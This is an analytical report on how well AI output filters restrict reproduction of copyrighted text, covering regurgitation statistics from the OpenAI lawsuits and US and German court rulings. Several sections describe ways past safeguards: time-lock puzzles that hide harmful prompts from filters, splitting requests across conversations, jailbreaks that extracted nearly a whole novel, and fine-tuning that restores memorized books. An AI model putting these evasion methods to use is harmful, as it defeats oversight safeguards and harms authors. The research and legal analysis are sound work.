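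Glukhov and colleagues describe another problem, which affects every kind of filter. A user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, while the filter sees only one piece at a time. A user could collect snippets of a book in a similar way. In both cases the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and if the pieces are very small, the user must already know most of the result, just as someone assembling a forbidden text from single letters would need to have the text already.

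Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there could be a language model and a set of harmful prompts that a filter cannot tell from the harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

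The standard puzzle is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut that needs only a few thousand multiplications for a 2,048-bit n, even if t is a billion. Everyone else has to do all billion squarings in order. In the proof, an innocent-looking prompt hides the harmful request behind such a puzzle. The model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't because it runs for less time than the model.

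A second theorem is about output filters. For any language model, there could be another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the other model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model.

Ball and colleagues proved these theorems using models they designed to defeat filters, and they call the models' behaviour contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016. That is a good reason not to assume that an external filter is enough. But their conclusion that safety "cannot be achieved" by filters outside the model goes further than their proofs, which show only that no external filter works for every possible model. A particular filter may still work well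 on a particular model. Glukhov and colleagues' result applies more widely, because it covers any model that meets their assumptions.

### What remains possible

Neither group rules out safeguards that read a model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues think safety requires access to the inside of the model. Glukhov and colleagues leave such safeguards out of their analysis but doubt that anyone could easily guarantee they always work. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where nobody expects a perfect filter and engineers also control who can use a system and monitor what users do with it.

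One proposed system would come with a guarantee. The developer writes a limited list of answers, checks each one, and lets the model only choose among them. An email assistant, for example, might summarise messages only in set sentences, with blanks for the sender, the date and the subject. The developer would also have to check that the approved answers are not harmful in combination, which takes far more work as the list grows. If the developer also fixes the list of permitted questions and removes any randomness, a lookup table can replace the model. As with snippet view, the developer would then know the most that any user could get, but users could ask only the questions on the list.

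## How much protected text still gets out of restricted AI systems?

Snippet view has a fixed maximum, but a chatbot that writes its own sentences does not, so measurement is the only way to learn how much protected text gets past its restrictions. The amount depends most on whether the user is trying to get the text. In ordinary use, passages from the works in the OpenAI lawsuits appeared in roughly one ChatGPT conversation in a million. Researchers trying to extract a famous novel from a commercial chatbot have sometimes obtained almost the whole book.

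### What ordinary users get

The best evidence on ordinary use is a set of 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI handed over in the lawsuits, after removing users' personal details. An expert working for OpenAI searched them for text from the news publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim passages, a rate of 0.00012 percent, according to OpenAI's filing against the publishers. A search for the 212 books in the authors' case turned up 14 exact or nearly exact passages, or 0.00007 percent.

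The passages were short. Of the 14 from books, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI says that none made up more than 0.017 percent of a book. That figure seems too low for the longest passage, because the book would need more than 700,000 words, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. Still, 122 words would be only about 0.1 percent of a 100,000-word novel.

The plaintiffs' experts found no more protected text than OpenAI's experts did. The authors' experts searched 108 million conversations and identified 31 cases, or 0.00003 percent. Experts for The New York Times and the Daily News papers found a rate of 0.00011 percent for those papers' articles, and the other publishers' experts found lower rates. OpenAI's briefs are the public source for these numbers, but OpenAI would gain little by misquoting experts whose clients can correct it in court.

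Even at a rate of 0.00012 percent, a billion conversations contain 1,200 verbatim passages. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a company web page, reports that over a billion people use its models each week. If each of them had one ChatGPT conversation a week and the rate still held, ChatGPT would reproduce text from the publishers that sued about 62,000 times a year, not counting text from any other publisher.

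The low count is strong evidence in OpenAI's favour on market harm, because getting 30 words of an article once in several hundred thousand conversations is no substitute for a newspaper. It is much weaker evidence of how well the restrictions work. Most users never ask for anything protected, and including their conversations lowers the rate however well the restrictions work.

A better denominator would be the number of conversations in which protected text could plausibly have come up. In its objection to the order to hand over the logs, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about outputs, which leaves fewer than 2,000. If all 24 verbatim passages came from this group, the rate within it was at least 1.2 percent, or 10,000 times the rate across all 20 million. The 2,000 is only a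 rough ceiling, because the publishers had not yet received the logs when OpenAI wrote this.

### Whether the sample is fair

With only 24 cases, chance alone could have produced a count anywhere from about 15 to 36. More seriously, the publishers say OpenAI distorted the sample. In July they jointly asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

In their motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to do so after a court ordered it in May 2025 to keep them. Some of the deleted conversations were among the 20 million that the two sides had selected as a sample, so OpenAI replaced them. The publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10 percent of the sample, though the two batches they list, more than a million deleted conversations and 731,402 lost to a processing error, come to about 9 percent.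 They argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web, which is when it is most likely to have a news article in its input.

OpenAI then delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called that version "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable one in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say this version still hid many of their web addresses and names, which made their searches harder.

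These are one side's accusations. Even if the replaced tenth of the sample had contained regurgitated text ten times as often as the rest, OpenAI's expert would have found about 46 cases instead of 24, and the rate would still be only 0.00023 percent.

Conversations that could never have entered the sample are harder to account for. They include chats that users deleted or held with chat history off, and someone knowingly copying a paywalled article might well have done either. OpenAI defends its position on these chats on user privacy grounds. The publishers also say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all the logs from its programming interface, or API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The 20 million conversations come only from ChatGPT, so they don't show what users of those products saw.

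### The logs from before the filter

Bloomberg Law reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter was in use. These logs are the only way to tell whether a low rate of regurgitation with the filter running means that the filter is stopping a lot of protected text or that there is very little to stop.

Suppose regurgitated passages appeared in ten conversations per million before the filter and in one per million afterwards. The filter would seem to block nine out of ten cases. If the rate were one per million in both periods, OpenAI could still say that regurgitation is rare, but it could not credit the filter for that.

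Even a large drop in regurgitation might not be due to the filter, because OpenAI also changed its models and improved their refusal training in the same years, and people's use of ChatGPT changed too. A cleaner test would run the filter over the old answers and count how many of the known regurgitated passages it blocks, which would keep the users, prompts and model the same.

The 88 million logs probably consist of two collections that the News Plaintiffs describe, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and block regurgitation. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was searching these conversations while telling the court it had no practical way to search its logs. The results of those searches are redacted in the public version of the plaintiffs' motion.

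The authors' experts searched 108 million conversations, which is exactly the sum of these 88 million older conversations and the 20 million in the sample. If those are the logs they used, their 31 cases include any they found from before the filter. Even if all 31 came from the older logs, that would be one case in 2.8 million conversations. Text from the authors' books would then have been rare in ordinary use before the filter as well, so the filter could explain little of its rarity afterward. This is an inference from matching totals, however, and it covers only books. The rate for news articles may have been different.

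The authors maintain that regurgitation reaches users. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), their request for a ruling without trial, makes that claim in a section heading, but redactions cover nearly all the text beneath it. The brief also quotes an OpenAI presentation, which said that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate". That is a reason to have restrictions, but it does not show how often they fail. OpenAI writes that the authors have admitted that ChatGPT does not provide even excerpts of their books. The authors' brief emphasizes competition from AI-written books far more than regurgitation.

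As a penalty for OpenAI's deletion of logs, News Plaintiffs want the court to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had kept them. If the judge agreed, the finding would be based on OpenAI's conduct in the lawsuit, not on a count of regurgitated passages.

### When the parties' experts tried to extract text

Both sides also tested how much article text they could get the models to reproduce. OpenAI's expert first used prompts about 710 randomly chosen news articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. He then picked 19 articles, one from each news outlet in the case, and used over 9,400 prompts designed to draw out their text. These prompts produced an average of 2.3 percent of each article.

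Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis, a publisher of technology and other websites, used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that OpenAI had never released, with settings available only through the API. They obtained partial text from under 2.6 percent of their clients' articles, and on average they obtained under 4.4 percent of each of those articles.

For a 1,000-word article, 4.4 percent is 44 words, or about two sentences. But 2.6 percent of the publishers' articles is about 280,000, based on the total of 10.8 million that PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* takes from OpenAI's brief. The 4.4 percent is also an average, which would be the same if two sentences of every affected article had been reproduced or if one in 23 had been reproduced in full.

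OpenAI's own expert extracted more text per article than the publishers' experts did. He obtained 2.3 percent of the text, while they obtained about 0.1 percent (2.6 percent of 4.4 percent) averaged over all the articles in their clients' claims. The most likely reason is that he used about 500 prompts on each of his 19 articles, while they used 250 million prompts for 10.8 million articles, or about 23 each. The two sides may also have counted matches differently. Either way, the publishers' low average does not show the most that anyone could extract.

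In the books case, the authors' expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts through the API. In nearly all of them, the expert supplied a passage from a book and told the model to continue it. By OpenAI's account, 0.53 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only three of the excerpts were longer than 300 words, all from one book by George R.R. Martin. The longest was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62 percent of the novel, and it also appears in Amazon's free sample.

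OpenAI also compares this result with the 16 percent from Google Books, but the two figures measure different things. The 16 percent was all the text the searchers gathered, added together, while the 0.62 percent is the longest single run. About 28,000 prompts succeeded (0.53 percent of 5.3 million), so the total for some books must be higher than any single run. OpenAI says that the authors' experts extracted far less than 16 percent of any book, which is probably true, but the brief gives no total to compare with Google's.

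Google was better at preventing long continuous excerpts. At 300 words a page, a snippet holds about 38 words, so the *Game of Thrones* excerpt is equivalent to 50 consecutive snippets. Google's permanent blocking made it impossible to get that many in a row.

### What independent researchers extracted

Ahmed and colleagues, who were not party to a lawsuit, tested Claude and three other commercial models in August and September 2025. They repeatedly asked each model to continue a book until it refused, it reached the end of the book, or they hit a set limit on requests. They then calculated near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, almost exact passages.

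For the first *Harry Potter* book, the results were:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 95.8 percent
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 76.8 percent
- Grok 3: 70.3 percent
- GPT-4.1: 4.0 percent

Gemini and Grok complied with the request to continue the text without a jailbreak. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed one, and GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude and would not continue past the end of the first chapter. Even so, GPT-4.1 produced 4 percent of a novel of roughly 77,000 words. That is about 3,000 words, more than the longest excerpt in the authors' lawsuit.

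Three-quarters of a novel, in order, is the kind of coherent block that the Google Books judges said would raise a different question. When the model complies with a plain request, there is also a weaker case for the usual defence of an imperfect restriction, that getting round it costs more than buying the book.

*Harry Potter* was not typical. The researchers tested eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less of a book. Claude reproduced nearly all of two of the books. The researchers had mostly chosen books that an earlier study found another model had heavily memorized, so these eleven were more likely than most books to be reproduced.

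Ahmed and colleagues also warn against reading the four percentages as a ranking. Each comes from a single run, with the settings that had worked best for that model. Like the experts in the lawsuits, the researchers used the developers' APIs rather than the ordinary chat apps, so they could adjust settings such as answer length. They told the four companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. After the 90 days, the method still worked on some of the systems.

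### What comes out when the restrictions are gone

The earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books, using versions without filters or instruction training. The researchers found that some models had memorized entire books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce whole copyrighted books nearly word for word when given a short opening passage.

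Comparing the text extracted from a model with and without restrictions shows how much the restrictions hide. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a larger Llama model, which Meta released both before and after instruction training. The version without instruction training yielded as much as 92 percent of a book, with unbroken runs of up to 2,680 words. For the instruction-trained version, the figure was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, but it rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after the researchers trained that version further.

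Developers sell this kind of further training, called fine-tuning, as a service, and customers use it to adapt a model to a task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from other books and compared the results with the originals.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36 percent of the text of each of the 81 test books, and no passage it reproduced was longer than 26 words. After the three models were fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, they reproduced an average of 48.5 percent of the text of each book by other authors. GPT-4o reproduced 92 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

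These percentages are higher than they would be under Ahmed and colleagues' measure, because Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more and combined 100 answers for every scene. About three-quarters of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent was in runs of 50 words or more, equal to about 3 percent of an average book. *Coraline* is again the exception, with 69 percent of the book in runs that long.

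The Murakami novels could not have taught the models the text of *Coraline*. To check that the books were already in the models, the researchers repeated the experiment on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* with other training material. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, worked about as well as Murakami's. Simple machine-written stories had little effect. The researchers conclude that training on familiar books restores a model's ability to output text it already holds.

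Some restrictions still worked after fine-tuning. Gemini often returned an empty answer with a code that named the book, including for *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Evidently, a filter outside the model was still checking the output after the model had stopped refusing. GPT-4o and Gemini can also be fine-tuned only through their developers, who could inspect the training material or withdraw the service. Nobody can do that for Llama or DeepSeek once their weights are public.

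### The figures beside Google's 16 percent

| System and works | Share obtained | Continuity | Effort | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, plaintiffs' books | Under 16% of each book | Scattered three-line snippets | Weeks of word searches | Plaintiffs' researchers |
| ChatGPT in ordinary use, 212 books | 14 passages in 20 million conversations | Longest 122 words | None | OpenAI's expert |
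| OpenAI models, news articles | Under 4.4% on average, from under 2.6% of articles | Averages only | Over 250 million prompts | Publishers' experts, reported by OpenAI |
| OpenAI models, 212 books | Longest run 0.62% of a book | 1,899 words | Over 5.3 million prompts | Authors' expert, reported by OpenAI |
| Four commercial models, first *Harry Potter* book | 4.0% to 95.8% | Long runs, in order | Plain requests for two models, jailbreaks for two | Ahmed and colleagues |
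| GPT-4o as released, 81 books | 7.36% on average | Longest 26 words | 100 answers per scene | Liu and colleagues |
| Three fine-tuned models, books by other authors | 48.5% on average | Mostly under ten words, but some runs over 460 | Fine-tuning, then 100 answers per scene | Liu and colleagues |

The results vary partly because the studies define a match differently. If a chatbot recites 3,000 words of a novel but changes one word in every 30, the unchanged runs are 29 words long. A rule that counts only exact runs of 50 words would count none of it, while a five-word rule would count 2,900 words. Ahmed and colleagues' measure tolerates small differences within a long passage, so it might count all 3,000.

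The choice of works matters even more. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads, a site for readers, and the share of it that they could extract. A randomly chosen news article may have appeared in the training data only a few times, while thousands of web pages quote *Harry Potter*. An average over millions of articles is therefore a fair estimate of how much text OpenAI's models reproduce in general, but a poor guide to whether a chatbot will recite a particular bestseller. That matters to the book's author because copyright protects each work individually.

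The lawsuits cover OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, while the independent studies tested models from 2024 and 2025. Larger models tend to memorize more, but developers have kept working on their safeguards, so newer systems could leak more or less protected text than these models.

Each tester also had a reason to prefer a particular result. OpenAI's expert wanted low numbers and the plaintiffs' experts wanted high ones, so the plaintiffs' low rates for ordinary use are the most convincing figures in the lawsuits. Funding can also matter. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs withdrew one of their key studies in October 2026, after it complained that their lawyers had paid for the study without disclosing the payment. Academic researchers have no client, but they look for striking failures, and Ahmed and colleagues reported the settings that extracted the most text. Their figure of 95.8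 percent shows what was possible with one book and one model, not what a reader who picked a book at random would get.

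## What weight have US courts given to AI output restrictions?

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that developers had made fair use of books by training language models on them. Both relied partly on how little of the books users could get the models to reproduce. In the first case, the authors conceded that point, so nobody tested the output restriction. In the second, experts for both sides tested it and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against a developer whose product did not show users the text it had copied.

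None of these rulings binds Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the cases against OpenAI in New York. He has to follow the Second Circuit's Google Books decision, because that court hears appeals from his.

### The Copyright Office's advice

The U.S. Copyright Office released its report on AI training in May 2025, a few weeks before the San Francisco rulings. Under the report's analysis, effective guardrails count somewhat in a developer's favor on the third fair use factor. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

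The Office also described a harm it called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could help people produce thousands of new ones that copy nobody's sentences but still take sales from human writers. Guardrails cannot prevent this, because a filter that looks for copied text would let all of those novels through. The Office thought market dilution should count under the fourth factor, while admitting that this was uncharted territory. The two San Francisco judges disagreed about whether such harm counts.

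### *Bartz*: a restriction that nobody challenged

Three authors brought *Bartz v. Anthropic* over the use of their books to train Claude. For his ruling, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the books and could have reproduced them almost word for word. But Anthropic had put software between the users and the models "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users". Alsup compared this with the snippet limits that had stopped Google's search tool from becoming a reading tool.

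This let Alsup assume the worst about memorization and still find that the training was fair use. Text that stays inside a model cannot replace the sale of a book. On the fourth factor, he relied on the authors' concession that the public had received neither copies of their books nor infringing imitations. He wrote that infringing outputs would make this a different case, which the authors could still bring if the facts changed.

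Because of the concession, Alsup had no reason to ask how often the filter failed or how hard anyone had tried to get past it. The Google Books judges had results from weeks of searching by the plaintiffs' own researchers, while Alsup had only an undisputed description of what the software was for. Within three months, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their result makes the ruling weak evidence that the restriction worked, though it doesn't contradict the ruling, since they used a jailbreak and the book's author was not a plaintiff.

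Alsup also described Google's rules as stricter than they were. He wrote that Google limited how many snippets from one book a user could see. Google set no such limit, and a user could keep collecting snippets by searching for new words. The Second Circuit had made a similar mistake in the TVEyes case. A developer that claims its filter is as good as snippet view should compare it with the rules Google actually used.

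The filter did not help Anthropic against the piracy claim, because that claim concerned how the company got and kept its copies rather than what Claude later showed users. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, and Alsup refused to excuse this as fair use. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and no appeals court reviewed what Alsup had written about training or the filter.

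### *Kadrey*: fifty tokens

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had given the models extra training, which it called "mitigations", to stop them from reproducing certain text. These mitigations were part of the models, which anyone could download.

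This time the court had evidence about the restriction. Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training data and could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert tested the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, which produced 50 tokens in 60 percent of her tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to read them.

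He relied on this finding under three of the four factors:

- **Purpose.** The authors argued that Llama repackaged their books because it could imitate their styles. Chhabria answered that copyright does not protect style, and that a model which yields 50 words of a book is not repackaging it.
- **Amount used.** Meta had copied the books in full. Chhabria thought this hardly mattered, since copying less would not have made Llama any less likely to produce a substitute for them.
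- **Market harm.** Snippets adding up to as much as 16 percent of a book had not done significant harm in the Google Books case, so he saw no threat in a far smaller amount.

The finding also helped Meta with the burden of proof. The plaintiffs argued that they needed no sales figures because the court could infer harm, as the Second Circuit had done in the Internet Archive case. Chhabria refused to infer it, partly because the Archive had lent whole books while Llama did not give users any significant part of a book.

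Fifty tokens is about 37 words, or 0.04 percent of a 100,000-word novel. It is also the shortest match that researchers usually accept as proof of memorization. If the experts designed their tests around that length, the tests may have stopped when Llama could still have reproduced more text. The comparison with Google's 16 percent may also be between a single passage and a total. The plaintiffs' expert largely settled both doubts when she conceded that Llama could not reproduce a significant share of the books.

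The finding covers only the *Kadrey* plaintiffs' books. Before its instruction training, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce some other copyrighted books almost in full, and an author of such a book would have had much stronger evidence. Chhabria left room for such a case in a footnote. He repeated the Google Books judges' warning that a coherent block of 16 percent of a book would be a different matter, and added that even a small portion can be significant if it is the heart of a work.

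### Harm that a filter cannot prevent

Chhabria set out three ways training might hurt the market for a book: the model might regurgitate the book, unlicensed training might deprive the author of licence fees, or the model might flood the market with competing books. An output restriction normally addresses only regurgitation.

He rejected the claim about licence fees as circular. Any copier who wins on fair use avoids paying for a licence, so counting the unpaid fee as harm would always weigh in the copyright owner's favour.

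Chhabria found the dilution argument much more persuasive and expected it to win cases for authors often. Meta argued that competition from new books matters only if those books themselves infringe. Chhabria replied that a machine-written romance still replaces a human-written one when a reader buys it instead. Earlier fair-use cases had usually compared one original with one later work, whose indirect effect on sales would be small, whereas a language model can produce millions of works.

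Alsup had taken the opposite view two days earlier. He had likened the complaint about competing works to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of new books. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because a single person with a model can produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. A filter that blocks copied text removes most of the market harm that counts under Alsup's view, but under Chhabria's the developer could still lose even if the filter worked perfectly.

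Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs had barely raised dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, and they offered no evidence about the markets for their books. Meta's expert found no effect on sales after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria wrote that his ruling, which binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, established that they had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful.

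He did mention one restriction that might reduce dilution. He would not assume that Llama could write competing books, because a developer could configure a model so that it cannot produce "book-length or book-style outputs". Users could easily get around a length limit by asking for one chapter at a time. A ban on anything written like a novel would be harder to avoid, but it would also stop novelists from using the model to draft scenes. Meta could not enforce either limit on people who had downloaded Llama and could retrain it.

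Chhabria also thought that Google Books differed from a language model because its index didn't depend on how well the books were written. The index only records which words appear where, so it would work just as well on books of gibberish, whereas a model needs well-written text to learn to write well. Training on a novelist's work therefore improves Llama's writing even if a filter stops it from quoting her.

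### *Ross*: a product that did not show what it had copied

ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, copied text that its customers never saw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that on September 29, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against the company, which had already shut down.

Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explained how ROSS's product worked. A lawyer typed a question in ordinary English, and the system returned relevant passages from about ten million copyright-free court opinions, without writing any text of its own.

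ROSS had to teach its search engine which passages answer which questions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The search engine thus learned from the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage mattered, but it showed customers only the words of judges.

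The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had sent the fair-use question to a jury in 2023. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters without a trial. He held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

ROSS got some credit for keeping the headnotes from its users. As Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) explain, Bibas applied the Google Books test to the third factor and found that it favoured ROSS, because ROSS had made none of the headnotes accessible to the public. But the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters, because ROSS had set out to compete with Westlaw and could have developed its product without infringing. According to the law firm FKKS, Bibas also rejected the defence of "intermediate copying", the argument that copying is fair when it is only a step towards a product that does not contain the copied work.

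The law professor Matthew Sag found this result puzzling. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), he objects that ROSS's outputs did not replicate the headnotes and that Bibas did not address cases such as Google Books on this point. ROSS made the same fact central to its appeal. According to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the question before the court is whether fair use protects training for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs".

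The Third Circuit held that fair use did not protect ROSS. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges treated training as an intermediate step in building a competing service. They accepted that using headnotes to train a program arguably differed slightly from showing them to lawyers, but called the use "minimally transformative at best". ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

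ROSS's system could answer only with passages from its bank of opinions, which didn't include the headnotes. This protected the headnotes better than a chatbot filter could, because no jailbreak could have extracted them. ROSS still lost, because lawyers who got good answers from it had less reason to pay for Westlaw, whether or not they saw a headnote.

HathiTrust's search tool also displayed none of the text it had copied, and HathiTrust won. The tool helped readers find books, while ROSS wanted to replace the service whose material it had used. The four Second Circuit cases did not settle what happens when a service has a strict output restriction and little transformative purpose. *Ross* suggests that such a service loses if it competes directly with the work it copied.

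The result may not carry over to chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, and both San Francisco judges found general-purpose models highly transformative. Chatbots aren't built mainly to replace a particular memoir, but one that answers questions about the day's news is closer to ROSS's system, because many readers go to a newspaper for the same answers. Chhabria also thought news might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI.

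### *Concord*: guardrails as a promise to the court

Music publishers including Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They asked for a preliminary injunction against both the training and the reproduction. The two sides then reached an agreement on the part of the request about outputs, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025.

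Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails on Claude and to apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change the guardrails as long as it does not materially weaken them. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing to block lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and explain in writing how it will fix the problem or state that it will not. The publishers can then take the dispute to the judge.

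The Authors Guild had complained that Google was free to change its snippet rules. Anthropic agreed to give up some of its freedom to change its guardrails for as long as the lawsuit lasts. Lee made no finding on whether the guardrails worked, and Anthropic did not admit infringement. The agreement removed the need for an emergency order about outputs. In March 2025, Lee refused to issue an emergency order about training because the publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm while the case went on.

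The agreement also left the publishers free to seek damages. In March 2026, they asked Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic filed its own request in April. It argues that training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

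The publishers replied in August. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises their argument. The publishers argue that Anthropic had no good reason to copy these lyrics because it says it had no particular need for them. They add that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic wanted the lyrics.

The first of these points is a real difference from Google Books. Google had to copy every book it wanted people to be able to find with its search tool, whereas Claude would probably write about as well without these 499 songs. Anthropic can answer that a model needs a huge amount of varied text, and that almost any single item in it could be left out with as little effect. That answer justifies copying on a large scale, but it doesn't explain why these particular songs had to be included.

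Lyrics are also harder to filter than novels. The 37 words that Chhabria considered trivial in a book would be about 15 percent of a 250-word song, and they might be the chorus. Google had switched off snippets for books of short poems for the same reason. A developer would therefore have to block much shorter matches for songs than for novels, which would also block more harmless phrases.

Lee heard arguments in San Jose on October 21, 2026, but did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she suggested "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, and asked how to divide up the case. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of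 outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Lee's remarks at the hearing are not a ruling, and she could still decide either way. But her question about categories matters for any claim based on guardrails. A filter that matches text can catch a complete verse from a known song but may miss a new song assembled from altered lines of several old ones. Lee would have to decide whether the new song infringes before anyone could call that miss a failure.

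### The arguments in the OpenAI cases

OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to find fair use in the cases brought by book authors and news publishers. It compares the experts' extraction results with the 16 percent in Google Books. The comparison is imperfect, but it carries more weight in New York than elsewhere because Stein has to apply the Google Books test.

The Copyright Alliance, an organisation of creators and copyright owners, filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs. It argues that the facts of *Google Books* were different, that OpenAI is wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and that earlier fair-use rulings do not decide later cases even when the technology is similar. It also argues that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* undermines the rulings OpenAI cites. That decision put more emphasis on whether a copier's use has the same purpose as the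 original.

The Alliance also wants Stein to count lost licence fees as market harm, and lists deals in which AI companies have paid for news, music and images. Chhabria has called such claims circular, but the Second Circuit counted lost licensing income against TVEyes. If Stein treats the market for training data the same way, OpenAI's filter cannot prevent this harm, because the fee was due when OpenAI copied the text.

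The US government has also taken part in the dispute. ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. OpenAI now quotes a US government brief in its defence against The New York Times, but Judge Stein does not have to follow the government's view of fair use.

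In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their books. He held that a jury could find a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* similar enough to the novel to infringe, and he left fair use for later. A summary can retell the plot and describe the characters without repeating any sentences, so OpenAI's Bloom filter would probably let it through. If a jury agreed with the authors, the very low rates of word-for-word copying in the ChatGPT logs would undercount infringing outputs.

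Stein had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. If he adopts Chhabria's view of dilution, he will have more evidence than Chhabria had, because the authors suing OpenAI have made competition from AI-written books central to their case.

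## Does a restriction protect the developer if the model is itself a copy, or if a user gets past it?

In a US fair-use case, an output restriction can help a developer because the judge considers how much of a copied text reaches the public. German law has no general fair-use defence. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that a language model that has memorized song lyrics is itself an unlicensed copy of them. By the court's reasoning, the model would still be an unlicensed copy even if a filter kept the lyrics from reaching users.

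### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the society that licenses music in Germany for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained its models on them. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) reports that GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how the chorus went. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, and the judges clearly recognised the songs despite mistakes in its answers.

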